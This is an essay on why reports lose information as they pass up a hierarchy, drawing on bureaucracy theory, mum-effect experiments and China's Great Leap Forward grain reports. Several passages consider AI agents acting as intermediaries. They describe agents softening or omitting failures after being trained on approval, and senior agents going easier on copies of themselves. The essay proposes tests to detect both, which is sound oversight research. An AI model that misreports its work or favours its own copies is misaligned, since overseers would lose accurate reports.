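# Why reports lose information on the way up: motives, limited capacity, and which of the two AI intermediaries would inherit

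## Two reasons a report loses information on its way up

Upward information loss is the difference between what people at the bottom of a hierarchy know and what people at the top learn. Some facts are distorted on the way up and others never arrive. Every organisation with several layers of management has this problem to some degree. A test engineer notices a fault, a supervisor summarises what a dozen engineers noticed, a director condenses several supervisors' summaries, and a minister or chief executive decides based on a page or two. Economists and organisation theorists have studied the problem since the mid-twentieth century, chiefly in government departments, armies and large companies. AI systems can now write the intermediate summaries, which adds a new aspect to the problem.

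In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs argued that officials inevitably distort what they relay to their superiors and that, under many common conditions, the distortions accumulate as the number of levels grows. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then have an overly optimistic picture of the bottom that mirrors their preconceptions.

If each of six transfers passes on half of what it receives, 1/64 of the original message arrives, or about 1.6%. Losses measured in the laboratory are smaller. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) collected results from three experiments in which people played subordinates and managers. The subordinates passed on 63%, 72% and 77% of the items that independent judges had marked beforehand as important. At 72% per transfer, 14% would remain after six transfers. That is an extrapolation,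 since the experiments covered only one step, from subordinate to supervisor, and a second manager may well cut less from a report that has already been trimmed.

Barndt points out that an organisation wants its members to filter what they report, and that a supervisor who received everything would be worse off. The problem is that a quarter or a third of the important items go missing and unimportant ones take their place. In two of the experiments, about one in six of the items passed up were ones the judges had considered unimportant.

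Reports lose information for two reasons. Motivational loss occurs because the sender is better off, or feels better, if the news is withheld or softened. Bandwidth loss occurs because a report must be shorter than what it describes, or because its reader cannot take it all in. Both look the same to the reader at the top, who receives an incomplete report either way. They need different remedies, since a longer report does little to help a frightened subordinate, and a promise of immunity does little to help an honest one who has only half a page. They also lead to different expectations about an AI intermediary, which has no salary to protect but still has to summarise.

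### Motives for holding news back

Career fear means withholding news because the receiver controls the sender's pay, promotion or safety. Downs's account of a bureau explains why the pressure is strong there. Superiors promote people on their own judgement of performance, and because no market prices the output, they have no profit figure to check that judgement against. Much of the evidence about a subordinate therefore comes from the subordinate's own reports. Downs thought that ambitious officials, whom he called climbers, and cautious ones, whom he called conservers, both act on self-interest. Climbers therefore have reason to leave out failures, and conservers to leave out anything that might lead to change.

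The research that Barndt reviewed supports this only in part. A 1962 study found that subordinates with a stronger desire for promotion reported less accurately, but two later studies found that ambition mattered little. Trust in the superior was strongly related to open and complete reporting in all four studies that measured it.

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. Psychologists have found it in experiments even where the messenger did not cause the news. It can occur without any threat, because the messenger dislikes delivering the news. Barndt cites a similar finding by the organisational psychologist Charles O'Reilly that subordinates who trusted their superior still tended not to pass unfavourable information up.

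People who withhold news out of loyalty do so to protect a colleague, a superior or the group, and may gain nothing themselves. One of Downs's types, the advocate, judges proposals impartially inside an organisation but defends that organisation against outsiders. An advocate might be candid with the head of the unit and bland with the ministry above it, and have a clear conscience about both. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, describes something similar in the American military, where deference and a can-do spirit make it hard for unpopular views to travel up the chain of command. An officer may sincerely believe that good subordinates solve problems without burdening the general with them.

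A sender's motives also depend on what they expect to happen if they stay silent. The economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon, whom Barndt summarises, listed three conditions under which people pass information up: telling brings the sender no unpleasant consequences, the superior would hear it anyway, or the superior needs it for dealings with a still higher level and would be embarrassed without it. In the last two cases, staying silent is riskier for the sender than telling.

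### Limits of the channel

Compression replaces a record with a shorter text that omits part of it. Deciding what can be left out requires knowing what the reader will need, and Barndt's project staff often did not know this. They saw only their own piece of the project, so they could not tell which of their facts had just become important to somebody else. A specialist may leave out the decisive detail in good faith because it looks routine to them.

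Reports can lose information because their readers have limited attention. Downs, who set out his theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), assumed that a decision-maker has limited time, can consider only so many issues at once, and can absorb only so much data on each. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases one consequence, that an official can effectively hear from fewer people as their messages get longer. An official with five hours a week for reading can hear from sixty people at five minutes each, or ten at half an hour each, so asking everyone for fuller reports means some of them go unheard.

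Format is the shape a report must fit, such as the fields of a form, a slide with a few bullet points, a chart, or a single coloured light on a dashboard. A fact may be left out because the form has no field for it, even when there is plenty of space on the page. Information is also lost when there is too little format. Barndt describes telephone calls and corridor talks in which one person changes the subject before the other has finished, and teams that have no agreed reporting format and so are unsure what anybody wants to know.

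A reader could repair many of these losses by asking questions, but a hierarchy makes that harder, according to an essay at Econlib, an online economics library. When a team briefs a manager who then briefs a vice-president, the vice-president does not talk to the experts, and any question has to go back down through the manager.

### A thousand observations and three layers

Suppose front-line staff make 1,000 observations, of which 50 are warnings and 950 are good news. Three layers of management separate them from the chief executive. The table shows what reaches the chief executive under each of four habits, assuming every layer has the same habit.

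| What each layer does | Items that arrive | Warnings among them | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a random half of everything | 125 | about 6 | 5% |
| Passes all good news and half the warnings | about 956 | about 6 | 0.65% |
| Passes half, dropping warnings first | 125 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes half, dropping good news first | 125 | 50 | 40% |

When each layer passes on a random half of the items it receives, the loss comes only from limited capacity. Three layers reduce 1,000 items to 125, and the 50 warnings among them to about 6. Warnings still make up about one in twenty items, so a chief executive who knows that each layer cuts by half can estimate that there were about 50 at the bottom. She can't tell what the missing ones were about. Each warning has a one in eight chance of reaching her, so if only one of the 50 concerned something fatal, she probably won't see it.

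When managers pass on all the good news but only half the warnings, about six warnings reach the chief executive, as with random halving, but in a report nearly eight times as long. Warnings make up about one item in 153. This loss is purely motivational, and it damages the chief executive's picture more than random halving does, because the report's length makes it look complete.

The third habit combines a length limit with a preference for good news, and no warning gets past the first layer. The first manager has room for 500 items and 950 pieces of good news to choose from, so he can leave out every warning without writing anything false. The managers above him can be honest, because no warnings reach them. Every layer has to apply the limit for the report to shrink to 125 items, but only the bottom manager needs a motive to leave out warnings. If the chain had no length limit and only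 the bottom manager dropped half the warnings, 25 would still arrive.

So a length limit makes it easier for a manager to act on a motive for leaving out bad news. If a manager with unlimited space omits a warning, somebody may later find that decision and question it, but a manager who must cut 500 items can always say that there was no room. A mild distaste for bad news, too weak to make anybody suppress a warning outright, is then enough to give warnings the lowest priority. In the last row of the table, the limit is the same but the manager prefers warnings, so all 50 arrive, along with 75 items of good news.

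Downs recommended redundant channels, and ways for leaders to bypass the middle levels, even though both look inefficient. In the example, if each level drops half of its information at random, a warning's chance of arriving rises from 12.5% with one chain to about 23% with two independent chains and about 49% with five. If all the chains drop warnings first, the warning won't arrive even with five. Simon's list of conditions suggests another effect, which this calculation leaves out. A subordinate who expects the superior to hear the news from another channel has a reason to report it first, so a second channel may change what subordinates prefer to drop.

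### Four tests

A reader higher up can't tell from a gap in a report whether motives or limited capacity caused it. Finding the cause requires changing the conditions of reporting or looking at other evidence. Four tests do this, and the expected results differ depending on the cause.

| Test | What it asks | Motivational loss predicts | Bandwidth loss predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Does the loss fall more heavily on unwelcome news than on welcome news? | Yes | No |
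| Capacity | Does the loss shrink when reports may be longer or readers have more time? | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Incentive | Does the loss shrink when the sender no longer gains or suffers from the receiver's reaction? | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Did the sender know, or act on, what the report left out? | Yes | Perhaps |

The direction test is the easiest to run because it needs only the record and the report. In the example, random halving lets through 12.5% of both the good news and the warnings, while managers who spare the good news let through all of it and 12.5% of the warnings. The test's weakness is that somebody must first decide what counts as unwelcome, which depends on the reader. Oliver Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* models American intelligence analysts in the Cold War whose career concerns lead them to shade their estimates towards what the president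 already believes. A president convinced that the Soviet arsenal was large would welcome a frightening estimate. An investigator who looked for a shortage of alarming reports could therefore find a surplus and wrongly clear the analysts. Latham's model predicts that the errors should follow the ideology of the president in office, and he set out to check this by comparing the estimates with credible figures from after the Cold War.

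Compression can also fail the direction test when the manager has no wish to please anyone. Warnings tend to be rare and unlike one another, while the same good news recurs, so a sensible-looking rule such as "report the five most common findings" will drop nearly every warning. A lopsided loss is therefore grounds for suspicion, but one would also want to check whether equally rare good news was dropped as often.

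The capacity test misleads in the most harmful case, when a length limit combines with a preference for dropping warnings. If the managers who drop warnings first have only a mild distaste for bad news, lifting the limit lets all 50 warnings through. The test then points to bandwidth, even though a preference determined which items went missing. Removing the distaste but keeping the limit lets only about 6 through. The two remedies recover 50 and 6 of the 50 warnings, which adds up to more than the whole loss. When motive and bandwidth interact, there may therefore be no answer to what percentage of the loss each caused, but we can say how much each remedy would recover by itself.

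The test can also wrongly suggest a motive. If the bottleneck is the reader's attention, longer reports only move the loss from the writer to the reader. The people at the top learn no more than before, and an observer may conclude that somebody is hiding something. Time pressure can also come from the supervisor's behaviour rather than the schedule. Barndt notes that subordinates cut a message short when the supervisor shows impatience or fatigue. Scheduling more time would not help them if the supervisor still seemed impatient or tired.

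The difficulty with the incentive test is knowing when the incentive has been removed. For example, *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) compares two theories about middle managers who decide which ideas to pass upward. In the economists' theory, managers share the firm's goals and know that their own judgement is imperfect, so they treat superiors as a second check and should pass more ideas upward, including doubtful ones, when there are more superiors above them. Psychologists expected the reverse, because a tall hierarchy makes people afraid of criticism or convinces them that they have no say in the result. In about 10,000 assessments of innovation proposals at a large consumer goods company, Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that in some cases managers passed fewer ideas upward when the hierarchy around them was steeper.

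They then separated the two psychological mechanisms in a laboratory study. Fear of negative feedback seemed to play a minor role, but participants were much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed that their efforts gave them no real control over the outcome. An investigator who had run the incentive test on them by abolishing criticism would have seen little change and might have mistakenly blamed limited capacity. The participants had a motive for silence because they saw no point in the trouble of telling, and by the definition above somebody who saves that trouble is better off. The ideas were proposals for new products and processes, which people may find easier to report to superiors than warnings, so the ranking of the two mechanisms may not hold for bad news. Even with bad news, though, removing the punishment leaves futility, embarrassment and loyalty in place.

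The knowledge test relies on evidence outside the report, such as a diary, a private message or an action, that the sender knew what was left out. A works manager who reports that a project is on schedule while quietly telling suppliers to expect a delay knows about the delay. Of the four tests, this one is the most informative when the answer is no, because nobody can withhold what they never knew. In the third row of the table, a no would clear both upper managers at once. A yes is weaker evidence, because people may know a fact without knowing that it is important, as Barndt's specialists did with the facts they left out. People may also arrange not to know. A director who makes it clear that he would rather not have the details has a motive, even though he can later truthfully deny knowing them.

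### Conclusions without their evidence

One common practice, which Simon and James March called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), fits neither kind neatly. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. For example, an engineer writes that a valve held in four tests out of four and that four tests are too few to be sure. Her supervisor writes that the valve passed testing. The entry on the director's list is "valves: no open issues". No one has suppressed a warning, and each sentence is a fair summary of the one before, but the reader no longer sees the doubt and so has lost the chance to reach a different conclusion.

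This loss causes errors when somebody higher up combines the conclusions. Suppose a system needs twenty components to work, and the team responsible for each is 95% confident that its component will. Each team reasonably reports that its component will work, and the director, seeing twenty favourable reports, tells the board that the system is ready. If the components fail independently, the chance that all twenty work is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the system will probably fail even though each team was probably right. The director could have calculated this if the teams had reported their percentages.

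Downs's own 1964 paper is an example of the practice. His book ran to about 180,000 words, and the American Economic Association allowed him 3,300 for the paper. He spent some 1,800 of those explaining his model and used the remaining 1,500, less than 1% of the book's length, to list some of his main hypotheses "denuded of all explanatory material". Leaving out the explanations was a sensible use of the space rather than concealment. But the reader learns that officials distort information and that distortion tends to build up over many levels without learning why Downs thought so or how sure he was, and can only take his word for it or refuse to.

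The four tests give mixed results for uncertainty absorption. It can lose the grounds for good news as easily as the grounds for bad, so the direction test may show nothing. Extra space helps only if the sender fills it with evidence and the reader works through that evidence, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The sender usually knew what the report left out. There can also be an incentive, because the person who states the conclusion decides what everybody above will treat as fact. The Nautilus page draws on the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye for the point that where information is plentiful and attention scarce, people who can tell signals from noise gain power. A middle manager may enjoy that power without having sought it. It seems best to treat uncertainty absorption as bandwidth loss in origin, because it begins with the need to be brief, though it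 also gives people in the middle of the chain influence that they can later use for their own ends.

### Software in the middle layer

*Rethinking the enterprise*, an opinion piece in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, treats every step in a hierarchy as a loss of knowledge and suggests that AI could reduce the number of filters. Whether AI would do so depends on which kind of loss the filters cause and on how the software works.

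These AI systems use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or access to a company's files, that let it carry out a task in several steps. Agents can form a hierarchy. A subordinate agent does a piece of the work and reports on it, while a senior agent assigns the pieces and condenses the reports for a human or for an agent above it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, so a senior agent with many subordinates has to work from summaries, as a director does. Bandwidth loss is therefore present from the start.

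Motives are less obvious in an agent, which has no pension or colleagues to protect. But developers commonly train models for approval, adjusting them to produce more of the outputs that a human or AI judge rates highly. If judges rate reports of success above reports of failure and cannot easily check the work behind them, this training makes reports of success more frequent, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a wish to please. Motivational loss in software therefore has to mean loss that occurs because outputs that leave out or soften the news earned better ratings.

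The four tests then apply to agents, and some become easier. An investigator can rerun the same agent on the same record with twice the space for its report, or with different instructions about what counts as success, which few organisations could do with a human manager. The agent's log of its steps also often shows whether it had seen the failure that its report omits. The incentive test still has a weakness, as it does for people, because changing the instructions removes the current reward but not the effects of past training. An agent that keeps reporting success after the reward has gone may look like a system short of space, just as a person who dislikes giving bad news keeps softening it for a superior who would never punish anyone.

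## Withholding bad news: experiments on the mum effect and studies of subordinates

A subordinate who kept quiet about a fault may not know which motive stopped her from reporting it. She may have feared for her promotion, dreaded the conversation and wanted to protect the colleague who caused the fault. To test whether people withhold bad news when they have nothing to lose, a researcher needs a setting without a boss, a job or a colleague to protect. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser created one in 1970, in the experiment that gave the mum effect its name.

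### A message for Glenn Lester

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment in which Rosen and Tesser told participants that they would be comparing deodorants. While a participant worked, an experimenter came in with a message for someone called Glenn Lester, who had not arrived yet. Lester was to call home immediately because there was some very good news for him or, in the other version, some very bad news. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him. Soon afterwards an actor playing Lester walked in, and the researchers recorded how much of the message the participant passed on.

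According to *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), 35 of the 36 participants told Lester that there was a message for him. When the news was good, 82% also told him so. When it was bad, only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. These percentages correspond to roughly 15 people and 5 people.

Limited capacity can't explain the gap, since "bad news" takes no longer to say than "good news". The participants also knew what they were leaving out. In a questionnaire, both groups said they had understood the message and felt equally responsible for passing it on.

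Because Lester was a stranger, the experiment removes two of the three motives, career fear and loyalty. Participants had no history with him, held no position above or below him, had not caused the news and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for telling him. If people soften news for a man they will probably never see again, a company that stops punishing employees for reporting bad news should still expect some softening. The experiment doesn't measure how much career fear would add.

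The experiment also shows softening more than suppression. Lester was told to phone home, which was the part of the message he needed, and he would have learned the rest within minutes. Some participants may have felt that a family's bad news should come from the family. Tesser and Rosen later listed such norms among six possible reasons for the effect, along with guilt, fear of the recipient's judgement and reluctance to spoil the recipient's mood. In a company, there may be no such phone call, and a director who hears only that there is "an update on the valves" might not ask what it is.

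In a 1972 follow-up that Head and colleagues also describe, a participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and then one actor returned. When the bystander returned, 85% of participants told him about the message and whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did.

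So people were willing to talk about bad news, but less willing to tell the person it would hurt. In an organisation, that person is often the manager responsible for the project, who is also the next person up the reporting chain. A colleague in another department, or an auditor, may hear about the fault first. This strengthens Downs's case for channels that bypass the middle levels, because someone the news doesn't hurt may hear things that the responsible manager never does.

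### Discomfort or a wish to look kind

Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. One explanation is private discomfort at causing distress. The other is self-presentation, the fear of looking callous or being blamed. If self-presentation is the reason, subordinates should speak freely when they can report anonymously, whereas discomfort should still make them hesitate.

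*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes a 1987 experiment in which Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested why people hesitate to give bad news. Participants told another person, who was working for the researchers, that he had done well or badly on a supposed intelligence test. Some believed he could see them and others believed he could not. Those who reported a failure and believed he could see them took the longest to speak, and the other three groups did not differ from one another. If sympathy had caused the delay, it should also have slowed those who reported a failure but thought they were unseen.

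An experiment with lost postcards suggests that people withhold bad news even when they have little impression to protect. In 1979, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* described leaving cards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders forwarded favourable messages more often than unfavourable ones, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They could post a card without ever meeting the recipient. They may have wanted to spare the recipient, or just enjoyed doing a pleasant favour more than an unpleasant one.

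The fear of being disliked has some basis, though. In 11 experiments described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard found that people dislike messengers who bring bad news, even when the messengers plainly had no control over it. When the recipient also decides on the messenger's promotion, a small dislike may hurt the messenger's career. The mum effect can therefore be hard to distinguish from career fear in an office, even though the two are distinct in a laboratory.

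Jayson Dibble, a communication researcher, noticed that most of the evidence for self-presentation came from studies of strangers. For his dissertation he recruited 165 pairs of women, some close friends and some strangers. One woman in each pair marked a sham test of social perception and then told the other that she had got either 17 or 6 of the 20 answers right. Dibble found that markers took longer to start speaking when the news was bad, and that friendship made no difference. He and Timothy Levine published the experiment as *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) and judged the results more consistent with self-presentation.

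The videotapes also showed that markers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They still delivered the bad news, but with a doubt they did not attach to good news. A reader further up would receive every result and still get a slanted picture.

In a separate experiment with 114 participants, Dibble added a middling score. Reluctance and delay both rose steadily as the scores got worse. This looks more like a graded preference for sharing better news than a special aversion to bad news. In the example of the 50 warnings, a mild preference was enough to do damage when space was short.

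### Dibble's exam scenario

In a later study, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), Dibble reached a different conclusion about the motive. He asked students to imagine that a close friend needed 75% on a final exam to graduate on time, and that they had accidentally glimpsed the friend's mark without anyone knowing. The friend then asked, in person, by text or by email, whether they knew the result. Dibble recruited 360 students and analysed responses from 309, after excluding 51 who could not correctly recall a detail of the scenario.

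On a 7-point scale, reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The channel made no detectable difference. Dibble also tested how well each of three fears predicted reluctance when the other two were held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in fear of distressing the friend went with a rise of 0.79 standard deviations in reluctance. The same rise in fear of blame went with a rise of 0.12 standard deviations. Fear of being judged negatively did not reliably predict reluctance.

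That gap may be overstated for three reasons. First, the analysis appears to have pooled the good-news and bad-news groups. People telling a friend about a pass mark have no reason to fear causing distress, so that fear may predict reluctance partly because it separates the two groups. Second, the friend's failure was his or her own doing, so participants had little reason to expect blame. Third, participants described their own motives, and Bond and Anderson suspected that people who explain their silence prefer to sound caring, which would inflate the reported fear of causing distress.

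Dibble points out that he measured feelings, while the earlier experiments measured behavior. I don't think his scenario overturns those experiments, but it makes it plausible that concern for the hearer is a cause of the mum effect when the hearer is a friend. A subordinate who likes the boss may have that concern too.

### What email changes

Dibble's finding that the channel made no difference is in tension with an earlier result. Sussman and Sproull (1999), in *Straight Talk*, had 117 participants deliver positive or negative feedback to a supposed student by computer, by telephone or face to face. Those who used a computer distorted the negative feedback less, but the medium made no difference to positive feedback.

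INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999), an announcement from the society that publishes the journal, describes the procedure. Each participant received an annotated résumé and a list of comments to deliver to the person who had supposedly written the résumé. The task required participants to say something, whereas in Dibble's scenario the friend did not know that the participant had seen the mark, so the participant could stay silent without anyone finding out.

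The two studies could be compatible because they measured different things. Sussman and Sproull measured how people deliver bad news when they have to, while Dibble measured how reluctant they are to deliver it. Someone typing an email doesn't see the reader's reaction, which may make it easier to state the news plainly, but they may be just as reluctant to start the email as to give the news in person. Dibble similarly suggests that people might not distort what they write but still hold back some of the news because they are reluctant to deliver it.

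He also suggests that the channel may matter only when the messenger chooses it. That explanation seems weaker to me, because Sussman and Sproull's participants seem to have had no choice of medium. An experiment that varied both the channel and the freedom to stay silent would test this better than either study does. If the distinction between whether to tell and how to tell is right, a company that moves its reporting to a written system should get blunter answers to the questions it asks, but no increase in warnings about matters it does not think to ask about.

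People who have to deliver bad news may choose to do it in person rather than in a blunter memo. Head and colleagues asked 35 students to play middle managers who had to pass a vice-president's budget decisions down to supervisors. When a request had failed, the managers preferred to meet in person, by two to one if the request was for pay rises. The researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid a meeting. Head and colleagues suggest that a meeting lets the manager explain the refusal and offer hope. This may be kind, but it can also make a refusal sound like a postponement.

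Sussman and Sproull thought that electronic messages might be particularly useful for reporting upward, where subordinates often distort negative information. But their participants wrote to someone who appeared to be a fellow student and could not demote them. An email to a boss also stays on file under the sender's name, so email could make subordinates more afraid for their careers even as it eases embarrassment.

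### Subordinates and their real superiors

Subordinates in real workplaces have something at stake when they report bad news, unlike participants in laboratory experiments, but researchers studying them have no record of what they knew. William Read's 1962 study, which Barndt's review cited for the link between ambition and inaccurate reporting, has this limitation. Read asked subordinates and their superiors separately about the subordinates' problems at work and used their level of agreement to measure how accurately the subordinates reported. Agreement was lower when subordinates were more eager for promotion, and this link was stronger when they distrusted their superiors.

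Disagreement is only an indirect measure of withholding. A superior may misjudge a subordinate's problems because the subordinate hid them, or because the superior was too busy to listen or remembers the job as it was ten years ago. Only the first is motivational loss. The link Read found between disagreement and ambition makes hiding a more likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why ambitious subordinates would have busier superiors, but it doesn't show that subordinates withheld information.

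Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly (1974) examined subordinates' trust in their superior, their ambition, and how much influence they thought the superior had over their future. Naheed Tourish (2007), in *The Dynamics of Upward Communication in Organisations*, reports that trust and influence were more closely related than ambition to how employees described their own upward communication. The finding on trust is safer than the one on influence, because all the studies in Barndt's review that measured trust agree on it. A superior's influence could work in either direction, because it gives a subordinate a reason to hide a failure but also a reason to take the problem to someone who can fix it.

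The employees in that study reported both their trust in their manager and their own openness. Someone who distrusts a manager may also give a gloomy account of their own openness, and someone who routinely softens bad news may not notice doing it. O'Reilly's later work on filtering dealt with part of this problem because it included laboratory experiments, in which the researcher gives the sender the information and can count what the sender leaves out. The finding that Barndt cites, that subordinates who trusted their superior still tended to leave out unfavourable information, suggests that trust reduces the loss without removing it. But participants who play a subordinate for an hour have no promotion to lose, so such experiments probably underestimate the effect of career fear.

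Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani (1986) surveyed more than 300 employees in eight ranks of a public utility, according to The Decision Lab. They asked about four kinds of distortion: blocking some of the information received, summarising it with uneven emphasis, withholding useful information, and altering it. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive reported less distortion, particularly less blocking, while those unsure what their role required reported more. The Decision Lab presents these results as the mum effect, which seems too broad. An honest employee with too much to pass on also blocks and summarises, and one with an unclear role may not know what the supervisor needs.

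In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks on a narrower question, whether they purposely withheld information from a supervisor or described an event so vaguely that the unpleasant details disappeared. Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor tended to feel more empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The link was stronger where people were less preoccupied with the bottom line.

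Because the definition includes purpose, the survey comes closer than Fulk and Mani's to isolating motivational loss. But it relies on employees to report their own silence and has no separate record of the events they kept quiet about. It also can't show whether empowerment makes employees speak up or managers give more freedom to those who already do. The result fits Reitzig and Maciejovsky's finding that people keep ideas to themselves when they feel they have no control over the outcome. Tourish, drawing on 105 interviews in four Scottish organisations, similarly identified cynicism, silence and conformity as the main obstacles to upward communication.

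Dennis Tourish recounts in *Critical upward communication* that people who reported directly to the chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer in the late 1990s later admitted avoiding him with bad news because they feared his anger. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, a senior employee named Sherron Watkins took her concerns about hidden losses to the chief executive. Within days he asked the company's lawyers whether there were grounds for firing her. These cases show that subordinates do fear for their careers and can be right to, but writers choose such cases because the companies got into trouble, so they don't show how often subordinates in ordinary firms keep quiet for the same reason.

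### What each motive requires of the sender

Career fear arises only when the receiver controls something the sender wants to keep and the sender expects the news to affect it. This can be a bonus or, as for officials during China's Great Leap Forward, personal safety. Rosen and Tesser's participants had nothing like this to lose with Glenn Lester.

An AI intermediary would inherit career fear only if readers' reactions to its reports affected what happened to the system or its later versions, and its outputs changed as a result. Training on readers' ratings meets both conditions when readers rate good news more highly. Instructions that describe a penalty for failure might also meet them, if the model responds as one would expect from text written by worried employees. Even without training, customers could meet the first condition by cancelling a product that sends gloomy summaries and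 keeping a cheerful one.

An agent has nothing to lose by reporting bad news if nobody rates its reports and its instructions mention no penalty, though earlier training may have left it with a habit of withholding. The people who report to the agent still have something to lose. An engineer who expects the agent to give the director her name along with the fault has the same reason to keep quiet as before. If the bottom manager in the example has already dropped all 50 warnings, replacing the two managers above him with perfectly candid software will not recover any of them.

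The mum effect can occur without a boss, but it requires discomfort at giving the news, concern for the hearer, or concern for how the hearer will see the messenger. The sender must also recognise that the news is bad for this particular hearer, since participants in the 1972 experiment spoke freely to a bystander.

An AI intermediary could reproduce the behaviour without the discomfort. Language models learn from text in which people soften bad news for those it affects, so a model might learn to do the same. Its reports would then be gentler, vaguer or shorter on failures when the reader is the person who will be hurt. An investigator could test this by giving the same agent the same record twice and changing only the reader, from the manager who owns the project to an outside auditor. If the auditor's version contains more of the failures, the agent has something that functions like the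 mum effect. The investigator could also check whether the agent questions the reliability of bad results more often than that of good ones, as Dibble's markers did. The advantage of email probably comes from sparing a human sender the recipient's reaction, so it is unlikely to help here.

Loyalty requires an attachment to someone the news would harm. It differs from concern for the hearer's feelings because that person is often someone other than the hearer, such as the colleague who made the mistake. Attachment can also favour candour, depending on whom the sender is attached to. Dibble cites research suggesting that close friends may be more forthcoming about bad news because they want to protect each other, and an employee may report a colleague out of loyalty to the company. Dibble's comparison of friends with strangers varied the sender's attachment to the hearer, but none of the mum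 experiments above varied attachment to a third person the news would harm.

Loyalty would carry over to an AI intermediary only if the intermediary consistently treated some parties' failures more leniently than others', for reasons unrelated to the failures themselves. The favoured party might be the person who wrote its instructions, the company that built it, or other copies of the same model. Copies matter most in a hierarchy of agents, where a model may summarise reports on work done by its own copies. An investigator could give a senior agent reports of identical mistakes, attributed in turn to a copy of that agent, a different model and a human, and count how many reach its summary. A difference would show favouritism, whatever its cause. Equal treatment would not show that the agent reports failures fully, because it might soften everybody's failures equally.

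## Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

Unlike participants in the mum-effect experiments, who had little to lose by telling the truth, officials in Mao Zedong's China could lose their careers by reporting a poor harvest. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years and merge farms into large people's communes. Grain output fell sharply in 1959 and 1960, and between 16 and 30 million people died in the famine that followed. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, argue that the central government failed to act for two years because local officials had reported enormous harvests.

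The paper is a preliminary draft, which Fan and colleagues also released as a Princeton University working paper. No journal seems to have published it. Its statistical results therefore deserve more caution than its description of the grain system, which draws partly on the memoirs and papers of officials who ran it.

### From the commune to Beijing

From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain. Peasants kept part of the harvest for food, seed and animals, paid a tax, and sold the surplus to the state at a price Beijing set. The state used this grain to feed the cities, supply provinces with shortages, and pay for imported machinery. It also sold some back to peasants who could not feed themselves, and officials called this sell-back grain.

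From 1955 to 1957 the government kept its grain purchases fixed, based on an estimate of each plot's normal yield, so exaggerating one harvest did not raise the amount a village had to sell. In 1958 it began to base purchases on the estimated harvest for the coming year, so an exaggerated figure could lead the state to take grain that peasants needed to eat.

Communes reported to counties, counties to provinces, and provinces to Beijing, and Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete on output. Officials called a record yield a sputnik, after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, about 15 tonnes per hectare. By 22 September the wheat record was 8,585 jin per mu, in Qinghai. Claims for rice rose from 3,275 jin per mu in July to 60,437 in September, or about 45 kilograms of grain per square metre.

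Officials had seen sceptics punished and supporters promoted. Early in 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, confess to excessive caution. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan, lost his post for doubting the new policies. Ke Qingshi, who supported them, rose to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party.

Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with the output statisticians calculated after the famine. Every province had over-reported. The table gives some of the figures, in millions of tons.

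| Province | Reported harvest | Real harvest | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154.2% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 102.7% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |
| All 22 provinces | 417.4 | 185.7 | 124.8% |

On the direction test, all 22 provinces erred upwards. If each had been equally likely to err upwards or downwards, this would happen about once in four million times. The provinces weren't independent, since they were copying and outbidding one another, and a shared honest mistake about the new farming methods could also have pushed every figure up. But the errors changed direction when the rewards changed. Before the Leap, many local leaders had under-reported harvests, which left more grain in the village.

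Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu each reported exactly 22.5 million tons, although their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million. These figures don't look like measurements. The provinces may have been reporting a target or matching a neighbour's claim.

Limited space can't explain the false harvest figures, because a true figure is no longer than a false one. Some officials in the middle of the chain also had the true figures. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and depended on local bureaus, which answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, recalled in his memoirs that he had advised provincial bureau chiefs to report whatever numbers would please those leaders and to keep the genuine information in case Beijing asked for it later.

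Even an honest clerk or program would have sent Beijing a false total by adding up the communes' claims. A clerk or program with access to the bureaus' private figures and no job to lose could have reported the total accurately.

### Promotion and the grain quota

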